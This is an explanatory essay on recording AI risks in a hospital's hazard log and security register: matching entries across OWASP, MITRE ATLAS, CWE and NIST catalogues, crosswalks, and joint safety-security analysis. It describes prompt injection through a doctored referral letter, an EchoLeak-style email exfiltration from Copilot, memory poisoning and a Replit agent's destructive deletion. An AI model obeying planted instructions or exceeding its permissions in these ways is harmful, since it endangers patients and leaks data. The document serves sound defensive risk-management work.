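Some of the errors don't change a coarse score. Suppose each level of likelihood spans a factor of ten, so that one level covers rates from 0.01 to 0.1 a year and the next one down covers 0.001 to 0.01. The correct estimate of 0.04 then gets the same score as 0.07, so counting the invented dose twice makes no difference. Nor does pooling the two causes, since 0.04 and 0.08 are at the same level. But counting the pharmacist twice, the most dangerous of the three errors, gives 0.004, which is a level lower.

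A team would probably make this mistake without calculating any rate. Suppose it lowers the likelihood score by one point for each control in the row. A risk with likelihood 4 and impact 5 starts at 20. The pharmacist's review lowers it to 15, and "human-in-the-loop approval" lowers it to 10. If the hospital acts only on scores above 12, it won't act on this risk, because the team counted the same review twice.

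A duplicate cause does little damage as long as people read each row separately. It matters when someone adds up the scores, counts the red squares on a chart for the board, or funds only the ten highest risks. In the last case, the invented dose could take two of the ten places and push out another risk.

Excessive merging can also be a problem with scores, even though it made no difference in this example. A merged row needs a single score, and a team will tend to base it on the invented doses it has seen in testing rather than on a doctored letter that nobody has sent yet. If the scores for the two causes differ by more than one level, the row will be misleading. Conflicting ratings, missing owners and stale entries are just as likely with scores as with probabilities, and perhaps more likely, because two teams can use the same five numbers to mean different things.

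### When a duplicate is harmless or useful

Two entries for one cause do no harm if they refer to each other and only one counts toward any total. The security team may need its own row to show that it has considered every item on OWASP's list.

A duplicate can even improve the estimate if each team worked out the rate separately. Suppose the safety team estimated 0.3 invented doses a year from a trial on one ward, and the security team estimated 0.6 from the system's logs. The discrepancy, which a single entry would have hidden, gives the teams a reason to check whether the trial involved simpler cases or the logs include drafts that never became orders.

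Agreement between two ratings is reassuring only if they are based on different evidence. Chambers and Pearson warn that reliability data are often copied from one source to another, so several sources seem to confirm a figure that was measured only once. They suggest treating identical values as a sign of copying. If both of the hospital's teams rated invented doses "medium" after reading the same vendor's test results, the second rating doesn't independently confirm the first.

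The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many causes both teams missed. Suppose the safety team listed twelve causes of wrong doses and the security team listed ten, with six in common. The security team found half of the safety team's causes. If it also found half of all causes, there are twenty in total. The two lists together contain sixteen, so four are missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. The assumption is doubtful here because safety teams tend to find accidents and security teams tend to find attacks, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high. The hospital can do this calculation only if it has recorded which entries matched.

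## How can one tell that several catalogues name the same attack?

One can compare what starts the attack, which weakness it exploits, which component it affects and what would fix it, which is more reliable than comparing the entries' titles. Entries in different catalogues seldom match on all four points, but many overlap enough that even a careful team could record one attack three or four times.

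### One attack in five catalogues

In the hospital example, someone hides an instruction in a referral letter, and the assistant later retrieves the letter and obeys. A security team could reasonably choose an entry for this in each of five catalogues:

| Catalogue | Identifier and name | What the entry names |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, 2026 | LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection | A vulnerability, whether the input is direct or indirect |
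| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Mainly an outcome: the agent works toward someone else's objective |
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0051.001 Indirect (under LLM Prompt Injection) | A technique: something an adversary does |
| NIST AI 100-2 | NISTAML.015 Indirect Prompt Injection | A class of attack |
| MITRE CWE | CWE-1427 Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting | A weakness |

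An identifier needs its year, since LLM06 was Excessive Agency in 2025 and is Unbounded Consumption in 2026.

ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy come closest to the hospital's case. In MITRE's ATLAS, the parent entry, *LLM Prompt Injection*, covers malicious prompts in general. An adversary can type such a prompt directly, plant it in data the model will take in, or prepare one that a user's action or a system event triggers. The sub-entry *Indirect* covers planted prompts, which can be text or multimedia from a database or website and may be invisible to the user.

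But MITRE's ATLAS has another plausible entry, *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application* (AML.T0093), which covers getting a malicious prompt into an organisation through something outsiders can write to, such as email, a shared drive or a help desk, so that an AI will read it later. If the attacker sends the letter through the hospital's referral portal, that step is prompt infiltration, and the injection happens when the assistant reads the letter. These are two steps of one attack rather than two names for it. They can also occur separately. A clerk with access to patient records could type the instruction straight into one, which would be indirect injection without any public-facing application. ATLAS also has an entry for RAG poisoning (AML.T0070), where an adversary plants content in documents that a retrieval system indexes, so a team using ATLAS alone could write three rows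 about the same letter.

OWASP's agentic list describes the attack by its effect on the agent. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by one of the list's leaders, presents goal hijack as a change in what the agent is trying to do. The agent treats text in a PDF, an email or a retrieved document as an instruction, and a small planted line can change its whole plan. The slides give the example of a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker sends a company an email with hidden text. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, Copilot sends earlier messages and attachments out of the company.

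The referral letter could also fit other entries on the agentic list. If the planted line makes the assistant misuse its ordering tool, the attack is close to tool misuse (ASI02). If the assistant stores the instruction and follows it again the next week, the attack is close to memory and context poisoning (ASI06). Someone keeping a register based on the LLM list could file the Replit deletion under excessive agency or misinformation, but Sotiropoulos uses it as an example of a rogue agent (ASI10).

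Even within the same slides, Sotiropoulos calls ASI01 both "Agent Goal Hijack" and "Agent Behavior Hijack", and ASI06 both "Memory & Context Injection" and "Memory & Context Poisoning". The explanation of cascading failures (ASI08) repeats the one for ASI06 almost word for word, presumably through a copying slip, but the examples have little in common. For ASI06, an attacker corrupts the long-term memory of Google's Gemini, and for ASI08, a false alarm makes a network's automated defences shut down parts of the network. Software that matched entries by their wording might treat a renamed entry as new, and ASI06 and ASI08 as duplicates.

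### Techniques and weaknesses

MITRE's *CWE-1427* describes a flaw in how an application builds its prompts, where outside data is included in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish it from the developer's instructions. The flaw exists even if nobody attacks the application. MITRE lists "prompt injection" as an alternate term, but calls it an "attack-oriented term" and adds that the attack may be due to this weakness or to others.

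MITRE also runs D3FEND, a knowledge base about defending computer systems, which has copies of entries from ATLAS and CWE. Its copy of the CWE weakness *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* gives "prompt injection" as an unqualified synonym. The copy also lists no related offensive techniques, although D3FEND has pages for the ATLAS entries on prompt injection. Someone who matched entries by synonym would wrongly conclude that the attack and the weakness were identical, while someone who followed the links would wrongly conclude that they were unrelated.

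The hidden instruction is also the case where CWE-1427 is least certain to apply. In its usage notes for the entry, MITRE warns that the root cause might be a different weakness if an application generates prompts from third-party sources that it should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". Yet in the entry's description, MITRE includes applications that retrieve outside documents and tells developers to treat those sources as potentially malicious. MITRE doesn't name the other weakness, but one candidate is CWE-349, which covers accepting untrusted data along with trusted data.

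For the hospital, the choice depends on what went wrong. If the assistant needs to read letters from outside doctors, and the application pastes their text among its own instructions, CWE-1427 fits. If nobody meant the assistant to read unverified letters, the mistake was trusting the source. The attacker would do the same thing in both cases, so the hospital can't tell from an ATLAS identifier alone which flaw to repair.

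Conversely, one weakness can need different repairs. MITRE illustrates CWE-1427 with a program that takes two CWE numbers from a user and asks a chatbot to explain the difference. An attacker types a number followed by an instruction to write a poem. The programmer can stop this by accepting only "CWE-" followed by digits. That repair wouldn't work for a referral letter, which has to contain ordinary prose. The hospital would have to mark the letter clearly as untrusted text, and still couldn't rely on the model to treat it that way every time.

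In MITRE's other example for CWE-1427, an agent that tells jokes has a secret token in its instructions, and a user gets the token by asking about it. This could come under prompt injection, hidden context exposure or sensitive information disclosure on OWASP's list, so CWE-1427 does not correspond to just one OWASP entry.

*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) links OWASP's 2025 list to CWE and finds several weaknesses behind most entries. It maps prompt injection to CWE-1427 and to the weaknesses for cross-site scripting, SQL injection, code injection and command injection. MITRE classes CWE-1427 as a child of command injection, so the mapping includes both a general weakness and a special case of it. The 100 GitHub advisories that Shifat and colleagues sorted show the same many-to-many pattern, with 37 fitting more than one OWASP entry.

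Some of these links describe a sequence of events. MITRE lists real vulnerabilities as "chains" when one weakness leads to another. In one chain, prompt injection through a library that writes database queries let an attacker run Python code. The entry for prompting describes how the attacker got in, and the entry for code injection describes what the application then allowed. A team that recorded only the second might fix the code injection but leave the application open to other attacks through the prompt.

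### False output under different names

OWASP's "misinformation" (LLM07:2026) and "confabulation" in NIST's profile of generative AI risks seem to name the same problem, and they do when a model invents a drug dose.

NIST's term, confabulation, and OWASP's entry differ slightly in scope. Confabulation covers output that contradicts something the model said earlier or departs from what the user asked for, even if nobody acts on it. OWASP's entry focuses more on the decision or automated action that follows, and it now includes incomplete output. If the assistant leaves an allergy out of an otherwise correct summary, OWASP's entry plainly applies, but the omission fits NIST's term only loosely.

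Someone who searches the NIST profile for OWASP's title, "misinformation", can also reach the wrong entry, information integrity. That risk includes large-scale misinformation and disinformation campaigns, so the searcher might link a wrong dose in one patient's record to propaganda. The old OWASP title, overreliance, corresponds better to part of another NIST risk, human-AI configuration.

Security catalogues help even less. Singh and colleagues found no direct equivalent for misinformation in CWE, because false content comes from how models generate text rather than from a classical coding mistake. That is true of the invented dose, but a missing check on doses could plausibly come under CWE-1426, which covers applications that do not properly validate the output of generative AI. Singh and colleagues place misinformation under "content manipulation and social engineering". Social engineering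 means tricking people, so this category suits deliberate deception better than an accidental model error.

ATLAS covers adversary behavior, so its only entries on false output describe what an adversary does with it. "Discover LLM Hallucinations" (AML.T0062) and "Publish Hallucinated Entities" (AML.T0060) together describe slopsquatting. A software company could link both to misinformation as related entries, but the invented dose in the hospital example has no counterpart in ATLAS.

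### Four questions for a pair of entries

To decide whether two entries describe the same thing, a team can ask whether they have:

- the same trigger;
- the same weakness;
- the same affected component;
- the same fix.

If all four answers are yes, the entries are duplicates. If any answer is no, they may still be closely connected, but someone needs to record how. If one entry is too vague for the team to answer the questions, the team can't yet tell whether the entries are duplicates.

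The hospital's hazard log and security register both list the invented dose, as C1 and R1 respectively. The two entries are the same because they share a trigger (the model makes up a dose), a weakness (nothing forces it to take doses from a reliable source), an affected component (the part that drafts orders) and a fix (supplying the dose from the hospital's own tables). R3, the doctored letter, has a different trigger and weakness, because somebody planted the dose and the assistant treated text in a letter as an instruction. R2, the permission to submit orders, has no trigger of its own.

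Catalogue entries often fail the test because they are general. ATLAS doesn't specify which component of a hospital's software reads a referral letter, and OWASP's agentic list covers many ways to change an agent's goal. Log entries are more specific, so they can describe the same attack even when the catalogue entries behind them do not. Suppose the security team writes one row titled "indirect prompt injection" from ATLAS and another titled "agent goal hijack" from OWASP, and both describe a line in a referral letter that makes the assistant raise a dose. The test's four questions have the same answers for both rows, so they are duplicates.

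Two different problems can also share one catalogue entry. The hospital might have two rows under LLM01:2026, one for referral letters and another for a chat window where patients ask about appointments. Both involve prompt injection, but different software builds the prompts, so fixing one would not fix the other.

The question about the fix is the most useful of the four because teams tend to answer it concretely, but it is easy to misuse. It has to be about repairing the weakness itself, because a later safeguard can protect against many different causes. For example, removing the assistant's permission to submit orders would stop both invented and injected doses from becoming active without a clinician. The two would still have different causes, since the assistant would continue to invent doses and obey instructions injected through letters.

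### How the CVE programme counts

The CVE programme (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) assigns identifiers to specific, publicly known vulnerabilities in particular products, whereas CWE describes kinds of flaws. The programme's counting rules depend largely on whether someone could fix one vulnerability without fixing the other. If so, each normally gets its own identifier.

Suppose the hospital's assistant were a commercial product that pasted letters into its prompts unsafely and, by default, gave every account the right to submit orders. The vendor could fix either flaw without fixing the other, so under the CVE rule they are two vulnerabilities, even if one attack used both.

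The programme also considers where the code came from. Products that contain the same faulty library normally share an identifier, but if two companies independently make the same mistake in their own code, each product gets a separate one. CWE would classify all of these under the same weakness, so whether they are duplicates depends on whether someone is counting individual flaws or kinds of flaw.

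The CVE rule would yield fewer causes than the four questions do. Suppose the assistant can't tell text in a letter from an instruction. An attacker can exploit this, but an honest doctor's request to double the evening dose could have the same effect. One repair could fix both problems, so the CVE programme would count them as one vulnerability. A hospital safety team, however, needs to know about both the deliberate trigger and the innocent one.

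Neither method works very well for false output, since no patch will completely stop a model from inventing doses. "The same fix" must then mean the same change to the application, such as taking every dose from a table. That definition is reasonable for a hazard log, but the CVE programme would be unlikely to assign an identifier just because a model is sometimes wrong.

### Exact, close, broader, narrower and related

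Librarians and database designers have had a similar problem for much longer, because two libraries may index the same book under different subject headings. In 2009 the World Wide Web Consortium published the Simple Knowledge Organization System (SKOS), a standard for describing subject headings and similar vocabularies in a form that software can read. It has five relations for linking entries in different vocabularies that suit security catalogues well.

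| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Interchangeable for a wide range of purposes | The ATLAS entry for indirect injection and its copy in D3FEND |
| Close match | Interchangeable for some purposes | Indirect injection in ATLAS and in NIST AI 100-2 |
| Broader match | The other entry covers more | From indirect injection in ATLAS to LLM01:2026 |
| Narrower match | The other entry covers less | From LLM01:2026 to indirect injection in ATLAS |
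| Related match | The entries are associated, but neither is a kind of the other | From indirect injection in ATLAS to CWE-1427 |

These examples are judgements, and someone could argue for an exact match between ATLAS and NIST. The argument for a close match is that they classify attacks for different purposes. ATLAS treats the injection as one step in an adversary's operation, while NIST groups attacks by their goals and by what the attacker can control.

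The direction of a broader match is easy to get wrong. In SKOS, "A has broader match B" means that B is the broader entry. If someone reverses the two entries, software will classify every prompt injection, including one that a user types directly, as involving a planted document.

In SKOS, if A exactly matches B and B exactly matches C, software can infer that A exactly matches C. SKOS deliberately doesn't allow this inference for close matches, because small differences add up. For example, overreliance in OWASP's 2023 list is a close match for misinformation, the 2025 entry that absorbed it, and misinformation is a close match for NIST's confabulation. But confabulation is a model producing a false answer, and overreliance is a person trusting one. If the hospital treated the chain as an exact match, it would merge the invented dose (C1) with the pharmacist's failure to check (C2).

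If each link in such a chain holds for 90% of cases, and the exceptions are independent, three links hold for 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. In practice the exceptions tend to be the borderline cases that people consult the crosswalk about, rather than random ones.

Two entries can link to the same weakness without naming the same attack. Singh and colleagues map both sensitive information disclosure and system prompt leakage to CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information. Both links are reasonable, but leaking a patient file is different from leaking a set of instructions. A program that treated every link as an exact match would also equate cross-site scripting with SQL injection, since both are linked to prompt injection.

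A false exact match can produce many more, because software infers further matches from it. Suppose the entries in a group of four are correctly recorded as exact matches for one another, as are those in a group of five. One mistaken link between the groups makes all nine entries equivalent and creates twenty false pairs (4 × 5). SKOS provides a partial check, because it doesn't allow two entries to be both an exact match and a broader or related match. Software can find such a contradiction only if somebody has also recorded the other relation.

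### Two collections that keep the overlap

IBM's AI Risk Atlas, a public catalogue of AI risks, keeps its own entries and links them to those in other catalogues. It has separate entries for prompt injection, hallucination, and over- or under-reliance, so a false answer is recorded separately from a person's reliance on it. IBM's open-source toolkit for the atlas provides the links to lists such as OWASP's and NIST's, using the same five relations as SKOS. A user can see when two entries are only a close match, and can reject the link without losing either description.

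The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) deals with overlap by giving entries common codes. Its researchers extract risks from published documents, keep each document's wording, and sort the entries under two classification schemes. The first release, in August 2024, contained 777 entries from 43 documents. By December 2025 it had more than 1,700 from 74 documents. Some entries describe the same risk. If thirty documents warn about false output, the repository can have thirty rows for it, all under the heading "false or misleading information".

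One of the schemes classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI causes it, whether they do so intentionally, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. In the first release, the researchers coded 35% of the risks as intentional and 37% as unintentional. The rest fitted neither category, usually because the document did not specify intent. This coding shows that a catalogue can cover accidents and attacks together and still let a reader separate them, though the percentages reflect how documents present risks, not how often attacks happen.

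In the hospital example, the doctored letter would be coded as human, intentional and after deployment, and the invented dose as AI, unintentional and after deployment. The codes separate the two causes even though both lead to the same wrong order. They are less help in telling attacks apart, because a stolen password and a doctored letter could have identical codes. "Intentional" also doesn't always mean a human attacker, since the scheme allows an AI to cause harm intentionally. A team can use the codes to find entries worth comparing, but it still has to read the descriptions.

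### How far to trust a published crosswalk

A *crosswalk* is a table that links the entries of one catalogue to those of another. OWASP now has two large ones. The 2025 edition of its LLM list had links to other frameworks under each entry. Invicti reports that the 2026 edition replaces them with a single appendix that maps all ten risks to nine frameworks: MITRE ATLAS, MITRE ATT&CK (a catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general), CWE, NIST AI 600-1, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, and OWASP's own agentic list, list of data security risks for generative AI, and AI Vulnerability Scoring System.

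NIST AI 100-2 is not among the nine, so a team that wanted to connect the referral letter to NIST's taxonomy of attacks would have to make that link itself. The nine also serve very different purposes. ATLAS lists techniques, CWE lists weaknesses, the controls matrix lists things an organisation should do, and the scoring system rates severity. When OWASP maps prompt injection to a control, it presumably means that the control helps against prompt injection. Two risks that share a control can still be very different.

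The appendix cites a fixed version of each framework. Invicti welcomes this because the references stay the same when a framework changes. However, a mapping made in August may lack ATLAS techniques added by December. Fixed versions are still the better choice, because a reader can see what the mapping was based on and check what has changed since.

The other, larger crosswalk is OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (September 2026), which maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including those of NIST and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the EU's AI Act. OWASP recommends it for finding which controls address a risk and where an organisation has gaps, neither of which requires determining whether two risks are the same.

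The size of the project makes errors likely. Comparing 51 vulnerabilities with 25 frameworks means 1,275 combinations, and each framework may contain dozens of controls. At ten minutes per combination, a single review would take more than 200 hours. Under the project's rules, each mapping counts as unreviewed until a named reviewer signs it. This is sensible because an unsigned mapping can be a useful suggestion, but nobody has taken responsibility for it. Before the hospital uses a mapping to close a row in its register, it should check that the mapping is signed, then check the versions of both catalogues.

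A signature shows that someone looked at the link, but the link can still be wrong. Excessive agency is a good test because two independent accounts describe the weaknesses behind it. Singh and colleagues link it to missing authorisation and missing authentication (CWE-862 and CWE-306). In the advisories that Shifat and colleagues examined, injection flaws were the most common weaknesses under that entry. Both can be right, because Singh and colleagues judged the concept, while Shifat and colleagues described the flaws that people reported. But neither account fits the hospital especially well. Its assistant logs in properly and is authorised to submit orders, and the problem is that somebody granted that authorisation. CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges, is probably a better starting point.

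A crosswalk also helps only if people use the identifiers it points to. CWE-1427 has existed since November 2024, before the earliest of the 295 advisories in the GitHub study. It isn't among the ten most frequent weaknesses in the study, so it can't have appeared more than 11 times. Yet 18 of the 100 advisories in the sample involved prompt injection. Someone who followed a crosswalk from prompt injection to CWE-1427 and searched for it would probably miss most of the relevant cases.

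### Would two people draw the same links?

There is little direct evidence on how much people agree when they link entries in one catalogue to entries in another. The closest evidence is the high agreement between the two researchers who sorted the GitHub advisories. But their task was easier in one respect, because an advisory describes a specific flaw in a specific package, while two catalogue entries can both be vague. A mapper also has to decide whether two entries are related and, if so, how.

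Raw agreement can also overstate how well two people agree on which entries match. Suppose they compare each of the ten entries in OWASP's LLM list with each of the ten in its agentic list, which makes 100 pairs. Each person marks ten pairs as matching, and six of these are the same. They disagree on only eight pairs, so their raw agreement is 92%, but most of that comes from pairs that nobody would think of linking.

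Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Each person marks 10% of the pairs as matches, so by chance they would both say "match" for 1% and both say "no match" for 81%, or 82% in total. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. The two people agreed on six of the 14 pairs that at least one of them marked, so more than half of the links would depend on who drew up the crosswalk. This simpler figure may be more useful to a safety team.

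A language model can propose links much faster than a person can, but it needs the same kind of test. Two models may agree because they learned from the same published crosswalk, including its mistakes. Removing the titles and identifiers would help, because the model would then have to compare the descriptions. It would also help to include pairs that sound alike but differ, such as confabulation and information integrity. The test should present each pair in both orders. If a model calls ATLAS's indirect injection narrower than LLM01:2026 but doesn't call LLM01:2026 broader when the order is reversed, at least one of its answers is wrong.

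## Should safety and security share a log, and how are duplicates merged?

A hospital can keep one log or two, as long as each cause has a single main entry that both teams can find. Standards bodies and researchers disagree about how closely safety and security teams should work together. They write mostly about how to analyse or approve a system, and much less about the resulting record, so any account of their views on the number of logs is partly inference.

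### The case for one record

The UK Ministry of Defence gives the most direct advice, telling projects to keep a single hazard log, open to everyone with a genuine need for it, so that they all work from the same information. However, its procedure covers only safety and doesn't mention security registers. The advice seems to be meant for the several organisations that work on one piece of equipment, since the log may pass from a contractor to the Ministry's own staff when the equipment enters service. The same reasoning still applies to security, because people who can't see an existing entry may duplicate it unknowingly.

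Another of the Ministry's projects, SafSec, did bring the two fields together. *Combining Security and Safety Principles in Practice* (Cockram and Lautieri, 2007) describes it as a common method for safety assurance and security accreditation, which is official approval of a system's security. In the paper's example, aspects of security support the safety argument, and safety techniques support the accreditation. The hospital could do the same with a test showing that its assistant can't submit orders. Both teams would want that evidence, and they could share the test report without sharing a log.

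STPA-Sec goes further and combines the analysis itself, by extending STPA, the method that looks for unsafe commands, to cover security. Torkildson, Li and colleagues (2018) set out the steps in *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*. The analysts decide which losses are unacceptable, and these can include lost information as well as collisions. They identify the hazards, draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and look for unsafe commands. They then ask what could cause each command, using prompts such as "tampered feedback" to remind them of attacks. In the hospital, the invented dose and the doctored referral letter would appear on the same sheet as causes of one unsafe command.

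According to *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020), an advantage of this approach is that controlling one vulnerability may reduce several threats, while a team that reacts to threats one at a time has to keep up as they change. Removing the assistant's permission to submit orders is one such control.

But an analysis that starts from losses can overlook attacks that a catalogue would have suggested. *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (2022) applied three methods to one ship system and warns that STPA-Sec might not cover many well-known cyber threats. STRIDE, which checks each component for six kinds of attack, such as tampering and denial of service, was very good at listing them. If the hospital's analysts thought only about wrong doses, they could miss the theft of patient records,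 so they would still need a list like OWASP's.

The best general argument for working together is that safety and security measures affect each other. The survey *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (2017) argues that a joint assessment is more complete because it covers interactions between malicious and non-malicious risks. Torkildson and colleagues cite a classification in which a safety requirement and a security requirement can depend on each other, reinforce each other, conflict, or be unrelated.

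Separate logs are particularly likely to hide conflicts between safety and security. Suppose the security team sets the assistant's account to lock whenever a suspicious letter arrives. If the wards depend on the assistant, a false alarm could delay an urgent order. The lock would look sensible in the security register, but the risk of delay would be missing from the hazard log because nobody had told the safety team about the lock.

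### The case for two linked records

*Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), usually known as IEC TR 63069, is guidance from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) on using its safety standard for control systems together with its security standard. It recommends separate safety and security risk assessments within a higher-level assessment, where the organisation can weigh trade-offs between safety and security.

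The guidance depends on the idea of a *security environment*. Ladkin (2019), in a post titled *IEC TR 63069* to a mailing list for safety specialists, quotes the definition as an area "where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". As Ladkin summarizes the method, the security team assesses the risks and chooses countermeasures, which together make up the environment, and the safety engineers then do their own analysis, assuming that security is assured.

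The OPC Foundation, which publishes communication standards for industrial equipment, makes this assumption in one of its safety specifications. The specification covers only functional safety. It requires an appropriate security environment and leaves malicious attacks to a separate threat and risk analysis of the finished system.

This lets each team do the work it knows best, but Ladkin objects that the method doesn't require anyone to check that the security assessment is complete before the safety engineers rely on it. At the hospital, if the security team announced that it screened all referral letters, the safety team could leave doctored letters out of the hazard log. A doctored letter that got past the screening would then cause a wrong dose in a way the log didn't cover. Ladkin prefers a definition from ETSI, a European standards body, under which the security environment includes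 an explicit list of threats, which a safety engineer can at least check for omissions.

The hospital could deal with much of this problem by recording the assumption itself. The entry could read "we assume that screening removes instructions from letters" and link to the register, so that the safety team can reopen it when the screening fails a test.

The European railway specification CLC/TS 50701, *Railway applications* (2023), also favours separation, but of approvals rather than logs. One of its aims is to "separate safety approval and cybersecurity acceptance as much as possible", because the two have different life cycles. It also has a section on the interfaces between the two processes and a diagram showing when the teams should synchronise. A draft international standard for railways, IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), continues in this direction, with a requirement to manage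 the interaction with safety teams. It is listed for publication in February 2027.

#### Rates of change

Braband (2017), in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*, explains why safety and security have different life cycles. Railway contracts usually require support for more than 25 years, and some signalling equipment lasts much longer, while a newly discovered vulnerability can change the security risk immediately. If every security patch reopened the safety approval, either patches would have to wait for approval or the approval would never be finished.

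The argument is weaker for a hospital that uses an LLM. The vendor may replace the model several times a year, and each new version could invent doses more or less often than the last. The safety team would then have to revisit its entries about as often as the security team does.

#### Secrecy

A security register may describe exactly how to attack a system that nobody has fixed yet. The Ministry wants a hazard log to be accessible to all appropriate project staff and available to auditors and regulators, and notes that the log could come up in legal proceedings. If certain wording makes the assistant obey a planted instruction, a security team would have good reason to keep that wording out of the hazard log.

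This is an argument for hiding some details, not the whole entry. The pharmacists need to know that a letter can change a dose, what protects against this, and whom to call if they suspect it has happened. They don't need to know the letter's wording. The shared entry can describe the cause in general terms and give a reference number for the restricted details.

#### Probability

Braband argues that statistics and experience are a poor guide to attacks, because targeted attacks don't occur at random. Analysts can instead judge for themselves how likely an attack is, but a safety authority has to accept the result, and subjective probabilities are hard to defend when lives are at stake.

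Braband also describes a draft security standard that failed its vote. It included a formula for how much protection a system needs. The formula multiplied likelihood and impact scores, each from 1 to 5, and divided the product by 4, the risk treated as tolerable. Subtracting a quarter and rounding down gave the required security level, with a maximum of 4. A risk of 16 (4 × 4) led to level 3, and a risk of 20 (4 × 5) led to level 4. Braband objects that the scores are only ranks. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning.

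Analysts can instead rate an attack by the kind of attacker the system has to withstand. In the IEC's security standard for industrial systems, level 1 covers casual or unintended violations. Level 2 covers attackers with simple means, few resources and generic skills, and levels 3 and 4 cover attackers with more resources, specialised skills and stronger motivation. The system would need protection at level 2 or above against the doctored letter, since someone with no technical training could write one.

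This rating helps the hospital choose its safeguards, but it can't be added to an annual rate of invented doses. The two causes therefore need separate ratings, though a single log can hold both.

#### Hidden conflicts

Some researchers also think combining the fields makes the analysis worse. Torkildson and colleagues quote a 1999 paper by Eames and Moffett, who feared that consolidation would reduce developers' understanding of the system and that a unified approach "might actually hide the requirements conflicts that it aims to resolve". The usual argument for a shared log is that it reveals these conflicts, and both can be true. If the teams keep separate logs, nobody may notice that the account lock conflicts with urgent orders. But in a shared log, somebody may write down a compromise straight away, such as "lock the account after three suspicious letters", and a later reader won't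 know that the safety team wanted no lock at all.

*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper about the Chinese word that covers both "safety" and "security", describes Johnson and Kelly's Safety-Security Assurance Framework as a middle position. The two teams work fairly independently and exchange the right information at agreed points. Two linked logs would suit this arrangement. A small project could get much the same result from one log with restricted fields, which is less work to maintain.

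### What studies of joint analysis found

The ideal experiment would give the same system to a joint team and to two separate teams, then compare the hazards they found. None of the studies below did this, though they come close in different ways.

*In Search of Synergies in a Multi-Concern Development Lifecycle* (Skoglund, Warg and Sangchoolie, 2018) compares separate and joint safety and security work on a positioning component for self-driving cars. In the separate approach, developers satisfied a safety standard and then a draft security standard; in the joint one, they worked on both in parallel. One requirement was that the car's autopilot should switch on only on roads certified for it. The safety analysis gave this requirement the highest level of protection, and the security analysis produced a related goal, to protect the integrity of the data that the requirement depended on.

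The safety and security analyses overlapped very little. Encryption was the only countermeasure that served both purposes, and working in parallel saved no labour at this stage. The main benefit was that the developers were less likely to miss a dependency between safety and security. Testing overlapped more, because the same test environments and most of the same methods worked for both.

Skoglund and colleagues drew most of these conclusions from a model of the development process, so the conclusions don't show how many extra hazards a joint team would find. The autopilot example is still useful for anyone merging logs. Both goals mention certified roads, so a search for shared words would match them. But one is about where the autopilot may operate and the other is about tampering with data, so the log should link them rather than merge them.

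Braband found a larger overlap by comparing requirements. The security standard for industrial systems has 41 requirements at level 1. Railway safety standards directly cover more than half of them, and railway systems usually meet about another quarter through good practice. The remaining quarter mostly concern things like denial of service and tracing who did what. But level 1 deals with casual and unintended violations, which one would expect to overlap most with safety. The overlap is probably smaller at the levels designed to stop skilled attackers.

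Torkildson and colleagues compared three joint safety and security methods on a three-metre model of an autonomous boat. They used FMVEA, which examines components one by one; STPA with STPA-Sec; and CHASSIS, which starts from the ways people use the system. STPA and CHASSIS tended to take longer, with 30 hours spent on the boat's control diagram alone, but they helped the researchers identify more hazards. FMVEA mostly found failures of single components, and because it allows safety and security to be analysed independently, it could miss interactions between them. The researchers used FMVEA first, so they may have known the boat better by the time they tried the other two.

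The order of the analyses may also matter. *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, another study of an autonomous boat, found more safety risks when the security analysis came first than when the safety analysis did. STPA-Sec normally starts with the safety analysis. If the result holds elsewhere, the hospital's safety team should read the security register before it finishes its own list of causes. Doing so would have shown the team that the assistant could submit orders.

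*A comparative study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E method* had a better design for comparing methods. Two independent teams each applied a different joint method to the same conceptual ship. The study proposes combining the methods to use the strengths of each. But both teams used joint methods, so the comparison doesn't show whether joint analysis is better than separate analysis.

Separate lists can be hard to match even when both come from security teams. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), two teams analysed the same industrial system. One used STRIDE and recorded 27 threats, while the other used a variant designed to produce shorter lists and recorded 13. The researchers judged none of the threats wrong, but they marked 15 of the first team's 27 as having insufficient information. For example, that team agreed a phone could be hacked but didn't discuss how. Nobody could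 reliably decide whether such an entry duplicates another, which is a good reason to fill in the details before merging.

### Cisco's combined taxonomy

A shared log would be easier to organise if safety and security had a common set of headings. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) offer one in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*. They define AI security as ensuring accountability and protecting AI systems from unauthorised use, attacks on availability and loss of integrity. They define AI safety as helping to ensure that AI systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in line with human values.

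The taxonomy has two main parts. The first covers attacks and lists 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques for achieving them, and 112 more specific subtechniques. The second covers harmful content, whether or not an attack produced it, and has 25 categories in five groups. "Hallucinations / Misinformation" is in the integrity compromise group, along with unauthorised financial, legal and medical advice. Disinformation is in a different group, so the taxonomy separates a model's mistakes from deliberate falsehoods.

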